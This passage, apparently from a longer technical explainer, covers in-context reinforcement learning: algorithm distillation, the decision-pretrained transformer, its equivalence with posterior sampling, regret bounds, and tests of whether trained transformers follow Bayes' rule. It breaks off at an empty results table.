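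### Results that the simple rule does not explain

Much of the evidence from the 2022 experiments fits both interpretations. The learning curves in the main comparison average 100 runs, so a gradual rise doesn't show that any single run improved gradually. Suppose a wandering agent has a 10% chance of finding the goal in each episode and returns to it every time afterwards. About 65% of these agents would find the goal within 10 episodes and 88% within 20, and their average return would rise smoothly. Curves for individual runs would show whether the model jumps from failure to success or improves step by step.

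Marks's rule could also explain how the model improves on a mediocre recording, because a few rewards in the recording are enough to reveal the goal. Dark Key-to-Door needs a longer version of the rule, which requires remembering two places and the order in which to visit them, but this is still far from a general learning algorithm. Good performance on held-out positions does not show which interpretation is right either, because returning to rewarded squares works for any position.

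The bandit with the reversed reward pattern is harder to explain this way. When arms pay out at random, a single reward doesn't identify the best arm. A rule that repeats an arm after a reward and switches after a failure would abandon an arm with an 80% payout rate after one in five pulls on average. To score nearly as well as UCB, a model probably has to combine the results of many pulls and keep trying uncertain arms for a while. The test therefore suggests that algorithm distillation can transfer a real learning rule when the task requires one. It is weaker evidence about Dark Room, where the researchers used a separate model and a much simpler rule is enough.

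A more recent result suggests that algorithm distillation imitates its source algorithm's weaknesses. In the Dark Key-to-Door tests in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, it earned less reward than the decision-pretrained transformer, which trains on optimal actions. The paper attributes this to the poor performance of the source algorithm, a version of PPO. A model that had only learned to go back to the key and then the door should suffer less from a weak source, provided the data contained enough successful examples.

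Placing two rewards of different sizes in the room could distinguish the two interpretations more directly. An agent with the simple rule would keep returning to whichever reward it found first, while a general learner would sometimes keep exploring and then settle on the larger one. Moving the goal halfway through the test would also show how the model reacts when a location stops giving rewards.

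### What transformers can compute without changing their weights

Several proofs show that a transformer can run parts of a reinforcement-learning algorithm internally. Most concern temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate a state's value, which is the expected sum of discounted future rewards. After each step, the method moves the previous state's estimate toward a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If an agent moves without reward from a square with an estimated value of 0.2 to one with an estimated value of 0.8, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a target of 0.72 and an error of 0.52. With a step size of 0.5, the first square's estimate rises to 0.46.

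Xie and colleagues build on proofs by Wang and colleagues (2025), who showed that each layer of a transformer can perform one such update. Those proofs used linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism by which a transformer compares the items in its input. Xie and colleagues extended the result to softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use. In their construction, each layer updates the value of a state with the errors from all the steps in the context, giving more weight to steps from similar states:

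v_new(s) = v(s) + Σ_k K(s_k, s) · δ_k

Here δ_k is the temporal-difference error of step k, s_k is the state in which that step started, and K is the attention weight. The researchers set the weights of a 15-layer transformer by hand and tested it on 300 random tasks with different rewards, transitions and policies. Its errors fell as the context grew longer, although the weights were the same for all tasks.

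The mathematical guarantee needs stronger conditions. The context must include every state, and nearly all of a state's attention must go to earlier visits to the same state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the required share is more than 95%. Xie and colleagues also proved that their weights are a global minimum of a particular training loss, and similar weights emerged in their numerical experiments. Training could therefore end at these weights, but the proof does not show that it gets there from an arbitrary starting point. The construction only evaluates a given policy and does not choose actions.

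Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, studied algorithms that improve a policy. They proved that a single transformer block with linear attention can carry out an update of SARSA, which uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the value of each action in each state. The agent can then choose actions with higher values, collect new experience and update again. A similar construction works for actor-critic methods, the family that includes A3C.

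Liang and Lai also trained the block to reproduce SARSA's updates on 5,000 random tasks, each with nine states and four actions. The relevant parts of the learned weights matched the theoretical solution almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. On 100 new tasks, the transformer's returns closely followed SARSA's. The same frozen model also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task that was unlike the random training tasks. This result comes closer to meeting Marks's demand for a different task than anything in the 2022 experiments.

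However, the training was much more direct than in algorithm distillation. The input included SARSA's current parameters, the target was the updated parameters, and ordinary program code then used the updated parameters to choose actions. In algorithm distillation, the model receives only observations, actions and rewards, and must infer any hidden quantities from them. The proof of convergence applies only when training starts close to the solution and the model uses linear attention. In the experiments, a version with a single head of softmax attention fell short of the teacher. When Liang and Lai replaced a precomputed part of the actor-critic input with the raw features, the transformer no longer recovered the exact update.

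The proofs show that a transformer with fixed weights can run a reinforcement-learning algorithm, but they don't show what the Dark Room model learned. It is very unlikely to have learned A3C itself. An A3C agent's weights depend on all its experience since the start of training, and a transformer whose context covers a few episodes can't recalculate them once most of that experience has dropped out of the context.

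### Looking inside trained models

Examining the internal computations of an algorithm distillation model would be the most direct way to settle the question. Víctor Levoso Fernández proposed this in *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability*. He wanted to reproduce the method in a small model and test whether the model explores by imitating an incompetent agent, as Marks suspected, and whether the answer depends on model size and the number of tasks. He knew of no open-source implementation at the time. In a later proposal, *Out-of-context learning interpretability*, he wrote that he had trained such a model during 2023. By then the project was only a backup plan, and the proposal reports no findings about the model's internals.

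In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (2023), the LessWrong user tilker described a related project that was training small GPT-type models to solve mazes. The post covered the training method and what the team expected to find, and tilker promised results in a later post. Even successful results would have limited bearing on Dark Room, because these models learned from mazes rather than from the histories of reinforcement-learning agents.

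*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2025) studied Llama 3 70B on three tasks. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into simpler components, and found signals that correspond to temporal-difference errors. This is some evidence that temporal-difference learning can arise in a transformer whose weights were not set by hand. But Llama has about 70 billion weights and trained on a vast amount of text, while the Dark Room transformer was tiny and trained on a single type of task.

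The closest study of a small model is *From Memories to Maps*, in which Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a three-layer decision-pretrained transformer. One set of tasks used a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden reward, and the other used mazes that branch like a tree. Each location had a random code instead of coordinates, and the codes in the test were new, so the model first had to work out how the locations were connected. It reached nearly the highest possible return after seeing one reward. In the grid, it also took shortcuts through squares that were missing from its context.

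Fang and Rajan then looked for signs that the model used standard reinforcement-learning methods. If it estimated the value of each location, a linear readout of its internal activity should recover those estimates. In the grid, the readout worked well, but it matched straight-line distance to the goal better than the number of moves needed. In the tree mazes, it was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent from farther away.

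The researchers found no sign of step-by-step route planning either. Planning a route would require information about the places between the agent and the goal, but the model relied mainly on memories of places near the agent and near the goal. It still chose correctly when the researchers blocked its access to memories of the places in between.

In the grid, the model appears to build an internal map, calculate the angle from its position to the goal, and move in that direction. The researchers could read out both the position and the angle by the second layer. Blocking that layer's access to memories near the agent or the goal made the predictions worse, which suggests that the model calculates the angle there. In the tree mazes, the model appears to mark the memories that lie on the path from the root to the reward. It follows those marks when it is on the path, and otherwise goes back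 towards the root. Going back is a good default because only 6 of the 127 locations in the test maze require a move away from the root.

The grid strategy resembles Marks's rule with a map added. The agent remembers where the reward was and heads straight for it. In Dark Room, the agent receives its coordinates, so a model wouldn't need to construct the map. The comparison is limited because Fang and Rajan trained their model on optimal actions and supplied the exploration data, so its training didn't require it to learn how to explore or to imitate gradual improvement. An algorithm distillation model might combine the same kind of memory of the goal with an estimate of how competent the agent in its context is.

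## The decision-pretrained transformer: predicting the best action

A model that imitates a learning agent also picks up the agent's poor early choices. The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) avoids this by training to predict the best action instead of the agent's own action. The interactions in its context need not show learning progress and can even come from random actions. Lee and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, presented the method at the NeurIPS conference in 2023.

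### Training examples and deployment

Each training example consists of a query state, a set of interactions and an optimal-action label. To build one, the experimenters draw a task at random, let some policy act in it, and record the state, action, reward and next state at each step. They then choose a query state independently of these interactions and look up the best action for it. In Dark Room, an example might contain 100 random moves in a room where the goal is in column 3 of row 7. If the query state is column 6 of the same row, the label is "left". The transformer has to infer the goal's position from the interactions.

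The loss for one example is the negative log-likelihood of the label, summed over partial sets of interactions:

L(θ) = − Σⱼ log P_θ(a* | s_q, Dⱼ)

Here s_q is the query state, a* is the label, and Dⱼ contains the first j interactions. An example with 100 interactions therefore gives 100 predictions, all with the same label. The model learns to choose an action from very few interactions as well as from a full context. It needs both abilities when it starts a new task with an empty context that fills as it acts.

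Lee and colleagues used a small GPT-2-style transformer with four layers. Each interaction enters the network as a single token, without information about its position in the sequence, because the order of interactions usually doesn't matter for working out the task. In algorithm distillation, the order is essential because it shows the source agent improving.

In offline deployment, the model takes the action with the highest predicted probability. In online deployment, it samples each action from its predicted probabilities. The program adds the new interactions to the context at the end of each episode, so a reward received mid-episode doesn't affect the model's choices until the next episode.

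### Why predicting the best action leads to exploration

The trained model explores even though every label is the best action for an agent that already knows the task and has no need to explore. It does so because the context usually leaves some doubt about the task, and the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities reflect that doubt.

For example, a two-armed bandit might have two equally common tasks. Arm A pays out with probability 0.9 in task 1 and 0.1 in task 2, and arm B does the reverse. The label is A in every example from task 1 and B in every example from task 2. When the context is empty, half of the examples have the label A, so the best prediction gives A a probability of 0.5.

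Now suppose the context contains one pull of A that did not pay. This result has a probability of 0.1 in task 1 and 0.9 in task 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being in task 1 is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

Among training examples with this context, one in ten has the label A. The ideal model therefore plays A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. If it plays B and receives a reward, the probability of A drops to about 0.01. If B gives no reward either, the two failures cancel out and the probability returns to 0.5. On average, the model picks the better arm 50% of the time in the first round, 82% in the second and 89% in the third.

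This behaviour is Thompson sampling, since the chance of playing an arm equals the probability that the arm is the best. For tasks with states, the ideal prediction is

P(a | s, D) = Σ_M P(M | D) · π*_M(a | s)

where M is a task, P(M | D) is its probability given the interactions D, and π*_M is the optimal policy for that task. The ideal model in algorithm distillation averages over tasks in the same way, but with the source algorithm's behaviour in place of the optimal policy.

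In the example above, both arms provide equally strong evidence, so a greedy algorithm would also find the right one. Random choice is more useful when pulling the safer arm gives no information about the task. Suppose that A pays half the time in both tasks, B pays with probability 0.9 in task 1 and 0.1 in task 2, and 40% of tasks are of type 1. B's expected payout is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, which is less than A's 0.5. A greedy algorithm that knows these probabilities therefore always pulls A and never learns which task it is in. In task 1, it earns an average of 0.4 less per round than it would by pulling B.

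The ideal DPT model pulls B with probability 0.4 in each round until it first tries B, because B is the label in 40% of the examples. It has an 8% chance of not trying B in the first five rounds. After the first try, a payout raises the probability of choosing B to 0.86, and a failure lowers it to 0.07.

This kind of exploration requires a model that outputs a probability for each action. In *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) also studied decisions such as prices, where the model outputs a single number and training reduces its squared distance from the best one. The ideal model then outputs the average of the best actions across the possible tasks, with no randomness. They proved that in some problems such a model loses reward at a constant rate indefinitely.

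A pricing example shows how this can happen. Suppose a seller can charge any price p between 1 and 2. In one market the chance of a sale is 2 − p, and in another, equally common market it is 0.8 − 0.2p. The best prices are 1 and 2 respectively, so the ideal model starts by charging their average, 1.5. At that price the chance of a sale is 0.5 in both markets, so the sales data can't reveal which market the seller is in. The model therefore keeps charging 1.5, and on average it earns 0.25 less per round than the best price would in the first market, or 0.05 less in the second. Wang and colleagues did not observe this failure in their experiments, and they suggest that the small errors of a trained model provide enough exploration to prevent it.

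### Bandits with five arms

Lee and colleagues tested DPT in four main settings. In each, they set aside a fifth of the examples for validation.

| Setting | Actions | Examples | Interactions per context | Tasks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-armed bandit | 5 | 100,000 | up to 500 | new |
| Linear bandit | 10 | 1,000,000 | up to 200 | new |
| Dark Room | 5 | 100,000 | 100 | 20 held-out goals |
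| Miniworld | 3 | 60,000 | 50 | same 4 tasks as in training |

In the five-armed bandit, each arm's mean reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and every reward included noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The arms pulled in the training contexts were chosen at random, with frequencies that differed between contexts. Some contexts covered all the arms fairly evenly, while others consisted mostly of pulls of a single arm.

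The offline test gave each method a fixed set of pulls and measured how far the mean reward of its chosen arm fell short of the best arm's. One comparison method was the lower confidence bound (LCB), a cautious counterpart to UCB that subtracts the uncertainty term instead of adding it. Lee and colleagues used a term of √(1/n), where n is the number of times the arm was pulled. An arm with an average of 0.6 over 100 pulls has an LCB score of 0.5, while an arm with an average of 0.7 over two pulls scores about 0. LCB therefore chooses the well-tested arm, whereas UCB would choose the other.

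Across 200 test bandits, DPT matched Thompson sampling and did clearly better than both LCB and a rule that picks the arm with the highest average reward. The comparison with LCB is weak evidence for DPT, because the contexts were as likely to favour a bad arm as a good one, and LCB's caution towards rarely tried arms doesn't help in that case.

Online, the same model had about as much cumulative regret over 500 rounds as UCB and Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues had roughly tuned UCB's uncertainty term and given Thompson sampling the correct noise level and the correct average and spread of the arms' means. DPT had to learn all of this from its training examples. It also still performed well when they changed the noise to 0 or 0.5, and when they replaced the continuous rewards with rewards of 0 or 1.

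Prior knowledge can give a trained model an advantage over standard algorithms. Wang and colleagues trained transformers on optimal actions for a 20-armed bandit, a linear bandit, a pricing problem and a stock-ordering problem. In all four, the transformer had lower regret over 100 rounds than algorithms designed for the problem. The researchers attribute this partly to the transformer having learned which tasks are common and partly to its greedier choices. UCB and Thompson sampling are designed to do well in the long run, so they explore more than is worthwhile when there are few rounds.

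### Doing better than the algorithm that gathered the data

A hidden structure links the arms of a linear bandit. Each arm has a fixed list of features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weights that change from task to task. Lee and colleagues used ten arms with two features each. Without noise in the rewards, pulling two suitable arms would be enough to calculate the weights and then the mean rewards of the other eight arms.

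The training contexts came from a version of Thompson sampling that treated the ten arms as unrelated, so it learned about each arm only by pulling it. DPT did not receive the features either, but its regret in the test was much lower than that of this Thompson sampling and close to that of LinUCB, a version of UCB that uses the features.

DPT can improve on Thompson sampling in this way because its labels come from outside the recorded behaviour. A model trained to imitate Thompson sampling would not be expected to do so. Across a million examples, certain patterns of rewards on some arms correlate with particular arms being best, and DPT learns these correlations whether or not the data-gathering algorithm used them. This result is strong evidence that the training target, as well as the context, determines which learning strategy the model acquires.

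### Dark Room with held-out goals

For Dark Room, Lee and colleagues recorded 1,000 sets of 100 random moves for each of the 100 goals and trained the model on the sets for the 80 training goals. The labels followed a simple rule of moving up or down to the goal's row and then left or right to the goal.

In the offline test on the 20 held-out goals, the random recordings had an average return of 1.1. Given these recordings as context, DPT averaged 61.5. An agent that started in the corner and knew the goal's location would average about 92 over all 100 goals, so DPT reached roughly two thirds of the maximum. If the recording contained a step onto the goal, DPT walked straight there.

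Much of the remaining gap probably comes from recordings that contain no reward, which force the model to guess. After a wrong guess offline, the model either settles on the wrong square or walks in a loop, because its context stays the same throughout the episode and it always takes its most probable action.

With expert recordings, DPT was nearly optimal and algorithm distillation also did well, but algorithm distillation did worse than DPT with random recordings. Lee and colleagues explain that algorithm distillation learns to produce a better policy than the one in its context, not necessarily the best one. When the context shows random movement, a moderate improvement still collects little reward.

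Online, DPT started with an empty context and played 40 episodes. It learned faster than algorithm distillation and reached a higher final return than RL². PPO, starting from scratch, made no significant progress in those 40 episodes, because it needs about 100,000 steps, or 1,000 episodes, to learn a single goal. DPT did about as well on held-out goals as on training goals, but this is a mild test because a held-out goal in this grid nearly always has training goals next to it.

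In a variant of Dark Room, the goal stayed in one corner, but each task assigned effects to the five actions differently, so that "left" might move the agent up. DPT had to work out the assignment from its context. From 100 recorded steps, it found the optimal policy for all 20 held-out assignments, and in online deployment it was nearly optimal after one episode. This shows that the method can do more than remember a rewarded location.

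In Dark Room, transformers with two to eight layers had similar returns, as did transformers with different embedding sizes. But cutting the number of examples from 100,000 to 10,000 reduced the return.

### Miniworld and stitching

Miniworld tests whether DPT works with images. The agent stands in a square room with a box of a different colour in each corner, and only one box gives a reward. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it sees a 25 × 25 pixel colour image. Episodes last 50 steps. DPT solved the task offline from both random and expert recordings, and online it learned more efficiently than algorithm distillation and RL².

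Miniworld has only four tasks, one for each box, and all four appear in the training data. The model still has to find out which box gives the reward, but it could do so by choosing among four stored policies. The experiment is therefore evidence that DPT can handle images, but not that it generalises to new tasks.

Lee and colleagues also tested stitching, the ability to combine pieces of different recordings into a better path. They designed a Dark Room with three possible tasks and trained DPT on expert demonstrations of two of them. They then gave it demonstrations of those two tasks and asked it to solve the third. The model combined parts of the demonstrations into a new path to the goal. The paper illustrates this with a single plotted path, which shows that stitching is possible but not how reliable it is.

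### The same data with a different target

In these experiments, DPT learned from optimal labels, while algorithm distillation learned from PPO's learning histories, so DPT's advantage could have come from better data. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained PPO for 1,000 episodes on each of the 80 training goals. They used these 80,000 episodes as contexts for DPT and took the labels from the trained PPO policies.

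This version of DPT performed about as well as the one with optimal labels and better than algorithm distillation. A third version, which combined contexts from random actions with labels from PPO, was only slightly worse in some settings. Lee and colleagues say the version trained entirely on PPO data allows a direct comparison of the two training objectives.

In the earlier Dark Room example, an ideal imitator stepped towards the goal only 55% of the time after a first reward. With DPT's target, an ideal model trained on the same episodes heads for the goal every time, because the label is the action of the fully trained agent, even when the context comes from that agent's earliest episodes.

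The comparison is less fair to algorithm distillation than it appears, because Lee and colleagues gave both transformers a context of only 100 steps. That is one episode in their Dark Room, and about the shortest context with which Laskin and colleagues had seen any improvement. Algorithm distillation learns from changes between episodes, so it loses more from such a short context than the decision-pretrained transformer, which only needs the reward's location.

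Lee and colleagues tried to make algorithm distillation faster by training it to predict actions from 10, 50 or 100 episodes later, and they kept the best setting, 100. Even so, the experiment shows only that DPT makes better use of a single episode. It doesn't establish how the two methods compare when the context is several episodes long.

### The equivalence with posterior sampling

Lee and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, DPT behaves exactly like posterior sampling. The equivalence holds in bandits for the method as described so far, but tasks with several steps require a change to the model's input.

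A posterior sampler draws one task and keeps to it for a whole episode, whereas the basic version of DPT in effect draws a new task at every step. Suppose the context is empty and the agent is in the first column of Dark Room, in the sixth row from the bottom. Of the 100 possible goals, 40 are in higher rows, 50 are in lower rows, 9 are to the right in the same row, and 1 is the agent's own square. Because the labeled actions take the agent to the goal's row first, the ideal model moves up with probability 0.40, down with probability 0.50, and right with probability 0.09, and stays put with probability 0.01. After a step up, it may well go straight back down.

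For the theorem, the model also receives the states the agent has visited in the current episode and the actions it took there. During training, this part of the input contains random states labelled with their optimal actions. If the agent has moved up from the sixth row, the model therefore treats that move as optimal, infers that the goal is in one of the four higher rows, and continues in that direction. This lets it follow a consistent plan within the episode without storing the plan.

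Let ξ be a sequence of states and actions that makes up an episode, D the earlier interactions and M the actual task. The theorem states that

P_DPT(ξ | D, M) = P_PS(ξ | D, M)

for every possible ξ, where PS stands for a posterior sampler whose initial beliefs match the distribution of training tasks. The theorem assumes that:

- the model's predictions equal the true probabilities of the labels in the training distribution;
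- the training distribution covers every context and state the model may encounter;
- the policy that gathered the contexts had no knowledge of the task beyond the recorded interactions.

The proof goes through the episode step by step. Given the same earlier interactions, DPT and posterior sampling assign the same probabilities to the possible tasks, so their first actions have the same distribution. Each action the posterior sampler takes is then evidence of which task it drew. DPT updates its predictions in the same way because each sequence of optimal actions in its training data came from a single task.

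The assumption of exact predictions is the hardest to satisfy. Lee and colleagues justify it with the standard result that average squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of training examples if the set of possible models is limited and includes the correct one. But this average is over contexts drawn from the training data. Online, the model fills its context with its own actions, so it can reach contexts that were rare in training, where its errors may be much larger.

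Wang and colleagues consider this mismatch a neglected problem. They cite a regret bound from Lin, Bai and Mei's *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), with a term that can grow exponentially with the number of rounds when the labels and contexts come from different sources. To address this, they have the partly trained transformer generate two thirds of the contexts for the later stages of its own training. Chen, Du and colleagues found that trained models also depart from the theorem in practice on bandit problems (*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, 2026).

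### What the regret bounds guarantee

The equivalence lets Lee and colleagues apply existing results on posterior sampling to DPT. For tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the expected regret over K episodes is at most of the order of

C · H^(3/2) · S · √(A·K)

apart from logarithmic factors. C is the largest ratio between how often a task occurs in the test and how often it occurs in training. The bound grows with the square root of K, so the average regret per episode approaches zero.

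The guarantee is too weak to explain the Dark Room experiments. With 100 states, 5 actions, 100 steps and C = 1, the formula gives a bound of about 224,000 × √K over K episodes. An agent can't lose more than 100 per episode, so the bound is uninformative until K reaches about 5 million, but the test lasted only 40 episodes.

The bound also doesn't apply to the held-out goals, because they never occur in training and C is therefore infinite. A perfect posterior sampler whose prior covered only the 80 training goals would never head for one of the other 20. DPT's success on them must come from how the transformer generalises, which the theorem doesn't describe.

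The bound for linear bandits is more informative. With d features, A arms and K rounds, DPT's expected regret is at most of the order of d√K, compared with √(A·K) for Thompson sampling that ignores the features. For the two features and ten arms in the experiment, the factors in front of √K are 2 and 3.2. With 1,000 arms, they would be 2 and 32. Both are upper bounds that leave out constants, but they are consistent with the experiment, in which DPT did better than the algorithm that generated its training data.

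### When the source of the contexts matters

Lee and colleagues call a policy for gathering contexts compliant if it chooses actions based only on the interactions recorded so far, as random choice and Thompson sampling do. They proved that any two compliant policies lead to the same ideal model, provided they can produce the same contexts. This is because a compliant policy's action probabilities for a given record are the same in every task, so they cancel out in Bayes' rule. Lin, Bai and Mei likewise find that DPT's training target does not depend on the algorithm that gathered the contexts.

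The two-task bandit shows what happens when the policy has hidden knowledge. With a compliant policy, one unpaid pull of A leaves a probability of 0.1 that A is the better arm. Suppose instead that the policy knows the task and pulls the better arm 70% of the time. The choice of A is then itself evidence for task 1, and the probability rises to

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.21

If the policy always pulls the better arm, the probability is 1. The ideal model then keeps pulling A no matter how often A gives no reward, which is similar to the failure of expert distillation.

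Lee and colleagues trained a second bandit model on contexts that contained extra pulls of the best arm. When the test contexts had the same bias, this model behaved like LCB and did better than the original, which still behaved like Thompson sampling. If experts gathered the data, a frequently pulled arm is probably a good one, and a model trained on such data learns to use this pattern.

The PPO experiment falls outside the theorem for the same reason. A PPO agent late in training walks straight to the goal because it has trained on hundreds of earlier episodes, which a one-episode context doesn't include. The agent's moves therefore reveal more about the task than the recorded rewards do. DPT performed well anyway, perhaps because many of the contexts were episodes from early in training, when the moves revealed little.

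### Limits of the method

DPT needs good action labels for its training tasks. In a grid world, the experimenters know where the goal is and can write down the best move for each square. Most practical tasks have no such rule for choosing the best action. The PPO experiment shows that labels from a trained agent can be good enough, but each training task then requires a full run of reinforcement learning, as in algorithm distillation. Later studies have looked for ways to do without optimal labels.

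For tasks with several steps, Lee and colleagues tested what they call a practical approximation, which omits the extra input that the theorem requires. This omission may do little harm in Dark Room. A true posterior sampler walks to one square and, if the goal isn't there, waits until the episode ends, while a model that keeps changing direction sees more of the room.

The approximation can fail badly when exploration requires a long series of consistent moves. Russo and colleagues describe a corridor in which the agent starts in the middle and finds a reward at only one of the two ends, each N steps away. Episodes are just long enough to reach an end. An agent that draws a task once per episode walks to one end and learns which end has the reward. An agent that draws a new task at every step moves left or right at random, so its chance of walking straight to the reward is 1 in 2^N, or about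 one in a million for N = 20.

Even perfect posterior sampling has a weakness that DPT shares. Russo and colleagues give an example with k ordinary actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give nothing. A special action gives at most 0.5, but the exact amount reveals which ordinary action is the right one. A good strategy uses the special action once and then collects the full reward in every later round. Posterior sampling never uses the special action because it isn't the best action in any task.

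With 100 ordinary actions, posterior sampling needs about 50 attempts on average to find the right one. DPT has the same problem because the special action never appears as a label, so the ideal model gives it zero probability. RL² can in principle learn to use the special action because it trains on total reward over the whole trial. Algorithm distillation can also learn to use it, but only from a source algorithm that already uses it.

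## Whether a decision-pretrained transformer samples from a Bayesian posterior

Lee and colleagues proved that a decision-pretrained transformer is equivalent to posterior sampling if its predictions are exactly right. Real models train on limited data, so their action probabilities can differ from a posterior sampler's even when the models earn about the same reward. Theorists have worked out how much imperfect training can reduce reward. In October 2026, a group at Purdue University tested whether trained models follow Bayes' rule.

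### How the error depends on the training data

*Transformers as Decision Makers* treats algorithm distillation and DPT as two cases of one method. A context algorithm generates the interactions, and an expert provides the actions that the transformer is trained to predict. In algorithm distillation, the context algorithm is also the expert. In DPT, the expert is given the task and outputs the best action. The framework also allows an expert that isn't given the task but estimates the best action from the full interaction history, including later interactions that aren't yet in the transformer's input.

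As the training data grow, the model converges to the expert's average behaviour across all the tasks that fit the interactions so far. For algorithm distillation with a full-length context, this average is the source algorithm. For DPT in a bandit, it is Thompson sampling. Lin, Bai and Mei bound the difference in expected total reward between the trained model and this target. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the difference over T rounds is, with high probability, at most of the order of

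T² · √R · (√(log N / n) + √ε)

apart from smaller logarithmic terms. Here n is the number of recordings in the training data, N counts the noticeably different algorithms that the transformer can represent, and ε is the error of the best of them.

The distribution ratio R measures the mismatch between the context algorithm and the target algorithm. Each round of a run by the target algorithm has a ratio, which is the target algorithm's probability of the chosen action divided by the context algorithm's probability of the same action. R is the product of these ratios over all rounds of a run, averaged over many runs. In algorithm distillation the two algorithms are identical, so R is 1.

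In DPT, R can be very large. Suppose the contexts were collected by choosing uniformly at random among five arms, while the target algorithm has settled on one arm. Each round then multiplies the product by 5, so ten rounds multiply it by nearly 10 million. The bound then requires about 10 million times as many recordings to guarantee the same accuracy.

One remedy is to include contexts recorded from the target algorithm. If half of the contexts come from Thompson sampling, R can't exceed 2, and if a tenth do, it can't exceed 10. Lin, Bai and Mei varied this share from zero to all in a five-armed bandit with 200 rounds, and regret rose with the mismatch. Even with purely random contexts, the model imitated Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds, which is better than the theory predicts. Lee and colleagues had good results with random contexts over 500 rounds, probably because many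 of their contexts consisted mostly of pulls of a single arm, much like the record of a Thompson sampler that has settled on an arm.

### Which algorithms a transformer can approximate

Lin, Bai and Mei also proved that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate three standard algorithms. UCB-VI, the only one of the three for tasks with states, estimates rewards and transitions from experience and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

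| Algorithm | Setting | Layers needed | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | linear bandit, T rounds | of the order of √T | estimating the weights of the features by accelerated gradient descent |
| Thompson sampling | linear bandit, T rounds | of the order of √T | the same kind of estimate, plus a matrix square root that gives the random draws the right spread |
| UCB-VI | episodes of H steps | 2H + 8 | estimating the value of each action in each state, with the bonus |

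For LinUCB and UCB-VI, the proofs use a slightly randomised version that nearly always picks the action with the highest score.

Together with the error bound, these constructions give regret guarantees for trained transformers, but the guarantees require unrealistic amounts of data. For LinUCB with A arms and T rounds, the training error becomes as small as the algorithm's own regret after roughly T^6.5 · A³ recordings, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 200 rounds and 10 arms, that is about 10^18 recordings. In the experiment of this size, a transformer came close to LinUCB after training on 100,000. The theory therefore identifies what affects the error but greatly overstates how much data a model needs.

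In a second experiment, a transformer with DPT's training target had about the same regret as Thompson sampling, as the theory predicts. UCB did better than both, so copying Thompson sampling isn't necessarily the best strategy for a given bandit. The guarantee for trained models also covers only the kinds of tasks and contexts that occur in training. In early experiments by Lin, Bai and Mei, transformers did not generalise well to shifted reward distributions or longer runs.

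### Two conditions that a posterior sampler must meet

Two algorithms can have the same regret and still choose actions with different probabilities, so Chen and colleagues tested the probabilities directly. They define a posterior sampler as any model that behaves as if it started with some prior over tasks, updated it by Bayes' rule, and chose actions by a fixed rule for each possible task. The prior doesn't have to match the training tasks, so a model can't fail the test merely because it has an unusual prior.

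The first condition is that contexts with the same evidence must lead to the same action probabilities. In a bandit with normally distributed noise of known variance, the evidence about an arm consists of the number of pulls and the sum of the rewards. If an arm gave rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in one context and 0.5 three times in another, both contexts have three pulls and a total of 1.5, so the action probabilities must be the same if the evidence about the other arms is also the same.

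How well a possible mean fits the rewards depends on the sum of their squared distances from it. For a mean of 0.5, the sums are 0.18 in the first context and 0 in the second. For a mean of 0.6, they are 0.21 and 0.03. The difference is 0.18 for every possible mean, so it cancels out in Bayes' rule and both contexts give the same posterior. The order of the rewards doesn't affect the posterior either. Chen and colleagues call this condition sufficient-statistic invariance.

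The second condition, called the martingale property, is that beliefs must not drift on average when a model adds its own predictions to the context. In the earlier two-task bandit, where the better arm pays with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, one unpaid pull of A leaves a probability of 0.1 that A is better. The sampler then expects B to pay with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. A payout would lower the probability that A is better to 0.012, and a failure would raise it to 0.5. The average of these outcomes is

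0.82 × 0.012 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.1

which is the probability it started with. Imagined results can't contain new information about the task, so any average change means that the model's predictions and its updates are inconsistent.

The drift test comes from research on language models. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the example of a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a language model fills in the missing results many times, its forecast for the drug should stay the same on average. In experiments on simple synthetic data, they found violations of this condition in several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Predictions were stable over short continuations but drifted over longer ones.

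### Results for DPT and two variants

DPT predicts only actions, so it can't generate the rewards that the drift test needs. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in recordings of Thompson sampling, which makes its training similar to algorithm distillation.

All the models were small four-layer transformers. The team trained them on five-armed bandits with normally distributed rewards (Gaussian bandits), five-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1 (Bernoulli bandits), and ten-armed linear bandits. They used 80,000 training tasks for each five-armed type and 800,000 for the linear type.

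For each invariance test, the researchers drew 5,000 new tasks with one context each. They compared the model's action probabilities before and after a change that preserved every arm's number of pulls and total reward. One change sorted the interactions from the lowest reward to the highest. The other replaced each arm's rewards with their average plus random noise that summed to zero. They then tested whether the average difference in probabilities was zero. A random shuffle would reveal little, because the differences could cancel out even in a model that was sensitive to order.

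For the drift tests, the researchers fixed one starting context for each bandit and deployment mode at a given length. They had the model generate 5,000 continuations of 50 to 450 interactions and compared its average action probabilities at the end with those at the start. The table counts the tests that rejected the condition at the 5% level.

| Model | Invariance tests failed | Drift tests failed |
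|---|---|---|
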